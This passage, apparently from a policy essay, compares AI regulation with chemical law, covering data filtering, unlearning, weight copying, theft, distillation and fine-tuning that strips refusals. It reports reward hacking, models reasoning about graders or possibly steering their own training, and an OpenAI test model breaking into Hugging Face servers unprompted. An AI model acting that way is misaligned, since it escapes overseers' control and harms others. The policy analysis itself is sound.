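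Unlearned models do badly on tests of the forbidden subject, often worse than filtered ones, but fine-tuning quickly restores their performance. Rathi and Radford's largest RMU model needed only a thirteenth as much fine-tuning as their best filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one. Unlearning seems to leave most of the knowledge in place but disrupt the model's use of it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested a method used during pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, with one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The error columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers, and the last column shows how much medical text it had to be trained on to predict medical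 articles as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Added error, medical questions | Added error, biology questions | Medical text needed to undo it, million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

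Suppression during training made the model worse at medicine than either kind of filtering did, and it did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than token filtering or RMU. Undoing it took 2 million tokens of text, 20 times as much as undoing document filtering, but that is still only about as much text as 20 novels. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning, the suppressed and token-filtered models ended up about equally good at medical questions.

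These amounts are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi's models only had to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, and they could probably do much of this by learning the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models about specific facts. A law that required a model to resist a certain amount of fine-tuning would therefore have to specify the test as well as the amount.

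### Does filtering work on larger models?

All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the trend as models grow matters more than any single result, and that trend is encouraging. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between them widened with size in the filtered subjects and stayed small in the others. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern in medicine.

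*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, examines the effect of removing viral proteins from the training data. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict how a protein will behave. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without the viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much.

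The filtered models also improved with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, which is why the gap widened. A regulator worried about weapons would care about how much help a model can give, and a large enough filtered model might eventually give as much as a smaller unfiltered one does today.

The average also hides differences between viruses. Most of the effect on mutation predictions came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. A developer could therefore report a large average reduction even if filtering had barely changed the model's predictions for one of the viruses people worry about most.

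Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance of even their largest model with less than $80 of computing time. They estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text is the greater obstacle, since the research dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

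### Keeping images of children apart from sexual images

Makers of image models faced a version of this problem earlier. A model trained on pictures of children and pictures of adult sexual activity can combine the two to generate abuse images, even if its training data contained none. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. This is like keeping a chemical out of a plant because it is dangerous when mixed with another chemical used there.

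Several AI companies made commitments on child safety in April 2024, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025). Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* quotes a commitment to address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in training data. The report also shows a limit of such commitments, since Civitai, which hosts models made by others, reported that it had no training data to clean.

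*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing images of children from the training data would prevent a model from generating such material. The best of more than 20 automated detection methods found 94 per cent of the images of children. Image models often learn from billions of pictures, so missing 6 per cent would leave millions of pictures of children in the data.

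For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in, testing whether people could still get a picture of a child wearing glasses from models trained on filtered data. People needed at most 12 prompts to have a high chance of success, although the children looked at least six years older than those from an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children removed most of the remaining difficulty. The filtered models were also worse at harmless requests, such as a picture of a playground or a young woman.

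Removing the sexual images instead has not worked reliably either. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used image model, trained it without pictures that a detector rated as probably unsuitable, but other researchers still got explicit images from it. An earlier team removed all pictures of people and then could not get its model to draw a person. That probably prevents abuse images, at least until someone fine-tunes the model, but few customers would want a model with that limit.

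Better detectors might not solve the problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image models trained without any unsafe pictures still produced unsafe ones, in one case 16.6 per cent of the time. Further training on only safe pictures raised this to 25.3 per cent.

Filtering seems to work better on weapons knowledge than on forbidden images because weapons knowledge is largely specific facts that are hard to guess, whereas an image model can assemble a forbidden picture from ordinary parts.

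### What filtering costs

The direct cost of filtering is small, and a developer pays it once per model, whereas a classifier on the finished system adds to the cost of every answer. The indirect drawbacks are harder to estimate. A filter always removes some useful text, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that developers with enough computing power may do better with no filter. The paper is about quality filters, which remove badly written or repetitive pages. But if its finding holds for leading models, developers will have a commercial reason to filter less, and a safety filter would conflict with that incentive.

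*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that a method that keeps virology out of a model can also keep out information about a massacre or an opposition party, and users can't easily discover what was left out of the training data. China's training-data standard already requires companies to filter out content that incites subversion of state power, so this is a realistic worry. A law could reduce the danger by limiting the filtering to a few narrow subjects and publishing the list, but the same technique could still be used for censorship.

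Many developers already filter their data for other reasons. The developers of a model called Beam removed pornography, duplicates and unnecessary personal data, and left filters for individual harms to future models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Developers are hard to compare because their published descriptions often omit how much data they removed (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

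### Is dangerous knowledge like a solvent?

Replacing TCE with detergent works because a factory needs clean parts and can get them without TCE. But some users of an AI model need the knowledge that a filter removes. A vaccine researcher needs to know how viruses spread, and a company's security staff need to know how attackers break in. These users have no substitute for that knowledge, so a filtered model is a worse product for them.

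Roland and colleagues offer a partial solution. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the model learns from them only some of the time. The developer can later switch the module off for most users and leave it on for an approved laboratory, or delete it before releasing the weights. In a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, this method worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each group of users, and it took one training run instead of five.

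They measured how well the model predicted text in each subject. That is a reasonable proxy for knowledge of virology, but a weaker one for the ability to break into computers, which depends heavily on general programming skill. A model trained without any cybersecurity papers might still find a flaw in a program by analyzing how the program works. Removing that ability could make the model much less useful to programmers.

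#### Working out what is missing

Detergent does not turn back into the TCE it replaced in a factory, but a capable model might work out some of what its developer removed, either from traces that the filter missed or from related subjects. In an early example, the 2019 language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though its training documents were in English and contained only occasional scraps of French.

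The protein models provide evidence on both sides. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, so training on the other families did not readily fill the gap. But when the team fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, the model recovered 63 per cent of its lost ability to predict mutations in viral proteins on one benchmark and 33 per cent on another. It still did worse than an unfiltered model given the same extra training.

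Rathi and Radford think filtering could stop working at some size, because very capable models may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Nobody has published a test on a model large enough to settle this. The models that most need this safeguard are also the most likely to get around it by reasoning, so results from a model with 7 billion parameters are a weak basis for a rule about the largest models.

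#### Looking it up

A model can use information that was filtered out of its training data if it reads that information in a document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. Many AI systems can now search the web, so a user may not have to find the document.

The result is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. The researchers designed the questions to be easy for an untrained person with the abstract at hand. The test therefore measured reading comprehension, which a would-be attacker already has. A model's help would be more worrying if it could combine information from many papers, notice which one is wrong and explain why an experiment failed. A model without background knowledge may be much worse at this, but the test did not measure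 it.

O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The combined model usually failed to answer even when given the abstract. When they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract, none of their defences worked. They recommend filtering as one of several layers of protection. For a model that can search the web, another layer would have to be a classifier on the finished system.

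### Tendencies have no ingredient to remove

Knowing how to make a weapon is an ability, while lying to a user or faking a test result to finish a task is partly a tendency, since a model may be able to do these things and still not do them. Filtering training data has worked much less well against tendencies than against abilities. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which removing toxic or other harmful text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works better against precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without knowing any particular fact.

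Deception is especially hard to leave out of a model. Novels, histories, court reports and poker guides all describe it. A model trained on none of these would be bad at understanding people and useless for detecting fraud, and it might still learn to mislead if training rewarded it.

Chen and colleagues propose, but did not test, a narrower filter that would remove research papers on how an AI could deceive its developers or cheat in training. The filter might usefully make a model less skilled at avoiding particular safety checks, but a model can cheat without having read about cheating.

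#### Adding good examples

Developers may have more success by adding text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about AI. The models behaved worse when trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems, while extra documents about well-behaved ones cut the rate of bad behaviour in their tests from 45 to 9 per cent. The effect weakened after post-training but did not disappear.

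This is the best evidence yet that pretraining data affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows, and a developer could act on it at little cost. But 9 per cent is still far too high for a model that handles money or medical records. A rule based on this result would also be unusual because it would require developers to include certain data, whereas pollution law has mostly required firms to remove or reduce substances.

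#### When training itself teaches the wrong lesson

Some bad tendencies can develop after pretraining. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. If the tests have a flaw and the model happens to exploit it, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. This can happen even if the training data contains no description of the trick. The nearest equivalent to source reduction is to fix the tests and rewards, which means changing the process instead of an input.

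OpenAI has described a related problem in one of its models, which by the end of reward-based training sometimes reasoned at length about how its answers would be graded. In a safety test where the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction, such a model may correctly recognise that it is being tested but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. In some cases, the researchers could not easily tell whether the model believed it was in a test or in training. Their observations do not prove that the rewards caused this reasoning. If the rewards did cause it, filtering the pretraining data would happen too early to correct it.

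Reasoning of this kind could also make a bad tendency harder to remove. If a model chose its answers to influence its own training, it could keep a tendency the developer was trying to train out, and the developer might take the good answers as evidence that the training had worked. OpenAI's examples come from reasoning the model wrote down, so developers would lose this kind of warning if training pushed models to hide their reasoning.

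## What happens to built-in safeguards when a model is copied?

A copy of a model includes its weights but not the output filters and monitoring that the developer runs alongside it. The copy keeps the refusals that the model was trained to give, but people can easily remove them. It also lacks any ability that the original never learned, and adding one takes extra work, though researchers disagree about how much. Copying is therefore a problem for rules on how developers build models, but a worse one for rules that depend on filtering outputs.

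### The copying objection

A factory stays where its owner built it, while a model is a file. A critic of design-stage rules can build an argument on this difference:

1. A rule about how developers build models binds only the developers a government can reach.
2. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original.
3. Someone with a copy can run it out of the regulator's sight and remove its safeguards.
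4. People everywhere can therefore use a model that a developer built under one country's lax rules.

If all of this is true, a strict country burdens its own developers and still faces the same dangers.

A fast network link can copy a very large model in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second can move it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a more compact format, and its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. The same link would move them in about 19 minutes, and a 100-megabit home connection would take about 31 hours.

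Building a second oil refinery takes land, permits, equipment and years of construction, even with perfect drawings. Just modifying or replacing one hydrofluoric acid unit can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a copy is harder than making one. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of five Nvidia B300 chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the largest open models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced groups, because few others can run and fine-tune them. This protection doesn't last long. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

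For this objection, the main difference between a model and a refinery is that a model's owner can send copies of it to a million strangers. The difficulty of hiding emissions matters less, since they can be very easy to hide, even by accident, as Amoco's overlooked stacks at Yorktown showed.

### Open release

A model spreads most easily when its developer publishes the weights. Developers and users have good reasons to want this. Tse and colleagues point out that a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending private data to anyone, that researchers can study its inner workings, and that speakers of less common languages can adapt it. The owner of a closed model can withdraw it from customers who depend on it.

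The risk depends on how capable the published models are, and they are not far behind closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, the best open-weight models of 2026 trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, a gap Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Skill at cyberattacks is a more direct measure of danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI estimated in October that a newer model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking.

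These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Even ten months is short by the standards of legislation, as the EU's latest postponement of its data-quality rule was 16 months.

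There can be little time between a warning about a model and the release of its weights, as with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed.

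Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened it to more users through an online service, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped write. A staged release gives the developer a last chance to change the model or keep the weights private, but it doesn't make the published model harmless. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

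### Theft

A developer that keeps its weights private has to protect them from theft. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most capable states. Developers have since adopted some stronger measures. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Copying a terabyte over a 10-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes, but at a thousandth of that speed it would take more than nine days, giving security staff much more time to notice.

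Californian and EU law now require large developers to address the security of their weights, but leave most of the details to the companies. An incident in the summer of 2026 suggests that this may not be enough. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, without anyone telling it to. AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets (International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026)). Such secrets are usually passwords and access keys. The breach shows that an intruder can get deep into a leading developer's systems, and that the intruder may be the developer's own model. It is not evidence that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights.

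A model stolen early in development may lack some of the safeguards that design-stage rules require. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models, argues that regulators should require protection against theft starting early in development. A model whose weights were stolen right after pretraining would not yet have learned to refuse requests or gone through its final safety tests. But if the developer had filtered the pretraining data, the stolen model would still lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

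### Distillation through ordinary access

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without access to its weights. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller ones, but doing this to someone else's model without permission is contentious.

Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. Larger accusations followed:

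- In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.
- On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).
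- The same month, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. One campaign involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).
- At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

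China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

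The technique is common, as the ministry says and Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts. American developers would benefit commercially from restrictions on their rivals. EconoTimes also notes that the disclosures don't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

Kimi K3's results offer a weak clue. It achieved the most serious kind of software attack in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did in about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason, and a model trained on another's answers might well struggle most with the hardest problems. But the reason may instead be that Moonshot had less computing power or did little training for this kind of work.

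Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a competitor that wants a better programming assistant has no reason to collect refusals. An output filter still helps, because the competitor gets its data through the developer's service. If the filter blocks answers about weapons, the new model can't learn from them. Similarly, if the original model has no knowledge of virology, the new model can't get that knowledge from its answers.

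Developers can try to close suspicious accounts, but some competitors don't need accounts because they can buy records of other people's conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct access.

### How well safeguards resist later training

It is largely true that anyone with a copy of a model can remove the safeguards that make it refuse requests. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, in April 2026 researchers from several universities and AI safety programmes submitted an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight language model. A summary titled *Automated draft from LLL* reports that one tester cut the model's refusals from 100 per cent to 5 per cent with about ten hours of work and less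 than $500 of computing, and that the model kept its core abilities.

Kimi K2.5 was not unusual. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 after at least one attack. Most of the models were small, but the two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were just as vulnerable.

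Five of the 21 models had extra training meant to protect their refusals. The most successful defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general test score from about 45 per cent to 18 per cent, so few people would want to use it. The researchers then applied seven defences to three other models, and none withstood the full set of attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless material weakened refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer questions about its products could therefore damage the safeguards without meaning to.

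An attacker doesn't need to spend the $500 again for each copy. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

#### Unlearned and filtered knowledge

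Removing knowledge from a finished model works somewhat better, though less well than its inventors often report. Their papers describe defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps. A regulator that relied on developers' own tests could overestimate durability by a factor of ten or more.

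Filtering the pretraining data had seemed much more durable, mainly because filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and question this result. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on biology questions for 293 steps. The filtered model then answered 58.5 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered one. But when they first applied a preparatory step that took little compute and left the filtered model's initial answers unchanged, it reached 69.3 per cent.

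Their conclusion that filtering may do little or nothing to slow an attacker seems too strong. On questions left out of the fine-tuning, the prepared model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60 per cent, so the gap narrowed but may not have closed. The test was also short, with only three runs of each model, and learning to answer multiple-choice questions is much easier than learning to make a weapon. An attacker would still have to find and supply the missing material. Even so, the study makes it more likely that the figure of 10,000 steps is a result of how O'Brien and colleagues attacked the model rather than a fixed property of it.

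Rosati and colleagues also prove, by constructing a simple example, that a model can contain no information about the removed subject and still learn it in a single step. A regulator therefore can't infer from clean training data alone that a model will resist retraining, so someone has to test the model by attacking it.

Suppressing knowledge during pretraining may be more durable than filtering alone. As Glarou and Jaggi increased the size of their models from 113 million to about a billion parameters, the amount of medical text needed to undo suppression rose more than fivefold, while the amount needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly. If the trend continued, suppression would be much harder to undo in large models, but the largest model they tested is tiny compared with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Nobody has yet reported whether Rosati and colleagues' preparatory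 step would weaken suppression too.

The measurements below come from different tests, so they support only a rough ranking.

| What the developer did | What it took to undo it |
|---|---|
| Put a filter around the model | Nothing, because the user can leave the filter out |
| Trained the model to refuse | Under $500 and about ten hours, for Kimi K2.5 |
| Removed knowledge after training | Several hundred steps of fine-tuning, at best, in outside tests |
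| Filtered the pretraining data | Up to 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, but Rosati and colleagues largely closed the gap in 293 |
| Filtered the data and suppressed the subject during pretraining | About 20 times as much text as for filtering alone, in a small model |

With enough data and computing power, an attacker can undo any of these safeguards. The realistic aim is to increase the amount an attacker needs, and a law would have to specify how much is enough.

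### Nobody can recall a copy

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find it. According to *Certified Safe*, over 100 people had died by the time they retrieved the last 234 gallons. The recall did end the disaster, because nobody could drink the bottles the inspectors had taken.

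A developer can do something similar with a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which *Open Technical Problems* says people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user would decide whether to switch, and a user who wanted the fault would keep the old one.

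A mistake in the design of an open-weight model is therefore permanent. This makes careful design more important, but also makes a badly written design rule more harmful. If a regulator required a filter that missed one dangerous virus, developers could comply and publish their weights, and a later correction to the rule would apply only to new models. By contrast, a chemical regulator can lower an emission limit that was set too high, and every existing plant then has to comply.

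Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could make it do, rather than by how it behaves at release. They also want a lower threshold for dangerous ability in open-weight models than in closed ones, because the developer can't add protection later.

### Which rules still work after copying?

When a model is copied, output rules aimed at developers are the first to fail. A law can require every company that offers an AI service to run a filter, but someone who runs a copy at home doesn't go through such a company. Only safeguards the developer built into the weights can still limit what the copy does. People who make synthetic images of child abuse already take advantage of this, and *Open Technical Problems* reports that their most common tools are modified open-weight image models.

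Laws against harmful uses still apply to anyone who uses a copied model. The Take It Down Act covers someone who posts a fake intimate image no matter where the model came from. Such laws work best when the police can find the offender and the harm is small enough that punishment afterwards is adequate. They are a poor defence against someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

Design-stage rules differ in how well they work once a model has been copied. A rule that requires developers to train models to refuse harmful requests is useful only while the developer controls access to the weights. On current evidence, no refusal training meets the EU Code of Practice's standard that safety measures withstand malicious fine-tuning.

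A rule that requires developers to leave out a dangerous ability remains partly effective in every copy of the model, including stolen ones. A determined group with money and the right data can still add the ability, but someone who can only download a file may not be able to.

Limits on training apply before any copy exists. If a developer never trains a model, nobody can publish it, steal it or distil it. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is one such limit, and a requirement to get approval before a large training run would be another. These limits don't depend on how durable a safeguard is, but they also prevent the model's beneficial uses.

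Distillation creates a gap in rules that depend on a compute threshold. A company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers can reach similar abilities with less computing power, so the new model may fall below a threshold that the original exceeded. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by also setting thresholds for measured abilities.

Developers in countries with lax rules are still a problem. A strict country can block a company from selling a model, as the EU can, but it can't easily stop residents from downloading one. This problem affects every kind of AI rule, though, and it affects output filter requirements most, because a foreign developer can release an open-weight model with no filter. It is mainly a reason for the countries with leading developers to agree on rules. *Certified Safe* notes that few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so such an agreement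 would need to cover far fewer sites than one on factory emissions.

Governments already treat weights as something to control at the border, for commercial and strategic reasons as much as for safety. According to Forkast, China's Ministry of Commerce has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to their weights, and the US Treasury Secretary has hinted at sanctions. Neither measure would affect weights that people have already downloaded.

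## Is an AI model more like a factory or like a chemical on the market?

A model that stays on its developer's computers is like a factory in that a regulator knows who runs it and can order that company to change it. A published model is more like a chemical on the market, because it passes to thousands of people who use it in ways its maker never planned. The laws that control chemicals as products are largely separate from those that control factories, and their main tools are review before manufacture, a duty to supply safety data before sale, and phase-out. These tools work best when there are few producers and officials can define exactly what they are controlling. Few companies can build the most capable models, but a model is much harder to define than a molecule.

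### Review before manufacture

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Under the original law, the company had to submit the safety data it already had but did not have to produce more. If EPA did not act in time, production could begin. The GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. EPA staff often had to estimate a new chemical's hazards from those of similar molecules.

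Congress was more lenient with the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market. Companies could keep selling them without review unless EPA showed an unreasonable risk. To order tests, EPA first needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial, which was hard to get without tests. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of these chemicals. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of it. One reason was that EPA had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate.

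The exemption also put safer products at a disadvantage. A firm with a new, cleaner solvent had to notify EPA and wait, while its competitor could keep selling an old one that nobody had reviewed.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 with the Lautenberg Act. EPA must now reach a decision on every new chemical before production starts. It must also evaluate existing chemicals for unreasonable risk without considering what a restriction would cost business, as The Regulatory Review's *EPA Proposes Rollbacks to Chemical Regulation* explains. The act requires at least 20 of these evaluations to be under way at any time, and each takes about three years. At that minimum, EPA would finish about seven a year, while some 42,000 chemicals are in active use.

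A court can also overturn an evaluation after the regulator finishes it. Methylene chloride, one of the solvents that the Parker Hannifin plant gave up, killed at least 85 people in the United States between 1980 and 2018, mostly workers. EPA restricted it in 2024. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the Fifth Circuit threw out both the rule and EPA's finding of unreasonable risk on 15 September 2026. The judges found that EPA had not supported its analysis with substantial evidence, which is a stricter test than most agency decisions have to meet. EPA lost this case even though the solvent had a known death toll, so an AI regulator with a few months of test results on a new model should expect to lose some cases too.

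#### One decision per chemical or one per use

In September 2025, EPA proposed to reverse parts of its 2024 procedure for evaluating risks. It wanted to judge each use of a chemical separately instead of the chemical as a whole, and to assume again that workers always wear the right protective equipment. EPA had dropped that assumption in 2024 because it could lead the agency to underestimate the risk to workers.

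Both disputes have close equivalents in AI. Regulators can judge a model as a whole or judge each use separately, such as hiring or laboratory work. Testing a model with the developer's output filter on is like assuming that workers wear their masks. Such testing is reasonable for a closed model but not for an open-weight one.

Congress has also considered changing TSCA itself. In August 2026 more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). After the November elections, Aidala wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that Congress might still renew EPA's power to charge companies fees before the end of the year, but would probably not make larger changes.

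#### Exempting models that already exist

Lawmakers who regulate new AI models would also have to decide how to treat old ones. The EU's AI Act gives models that were on the market before August 2025 two extra years to comply, which is much stricter than TSCA's open-ended exemption. But a deadline has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

An exemption for existing models would probably matter less in the long run than the exemption for existing chemicals did. Manufacturers still sell solvents that were common in 1950, while most AI users move to a better model within a year or two. But the exemption could matter a great deal in the short term, because it would cover open-weight models that are nearly as capable as the best available.

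### "No data, no market"

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (2006), puts more of the work on companies. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) describes how manufacturers and importers have to gather information on the properties of their chemicals and register it in a central database. The duty applies to each company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year, and larger volumes require more tests. A company may not sell a chemical it has not registered, a principle known as "no data, no market". REACH also covers old chemicals, which companies had to register in stages by 2018, so the EU avoided TSCA's largest gap.

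Companies must supply the data, but authorities that want to restrict a registered chemical must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The burden of proof shifts to companies only for a short list of especially hazardous substances, which they may not use without an authorisation.

Registration also does not guarantee that the data in a file are good. Before issuing a registration number, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks only that the file is complete. It examines the quality of only a sample of files. The law originally set the minimum at 5 per cent, and the European Commission raised it to 20 per cent in 2020.

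National inspectors enforce REACH, and imports are their biggest problem. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) reports that inspectors in 29 countries recently carried out 2,603 checks. They found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and 16 per cent of the restricted substances they checked broke the rules. Inspectors may have chosen goods they suspected, so the rates for all imports could be lower.

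#### The revision that did not happen

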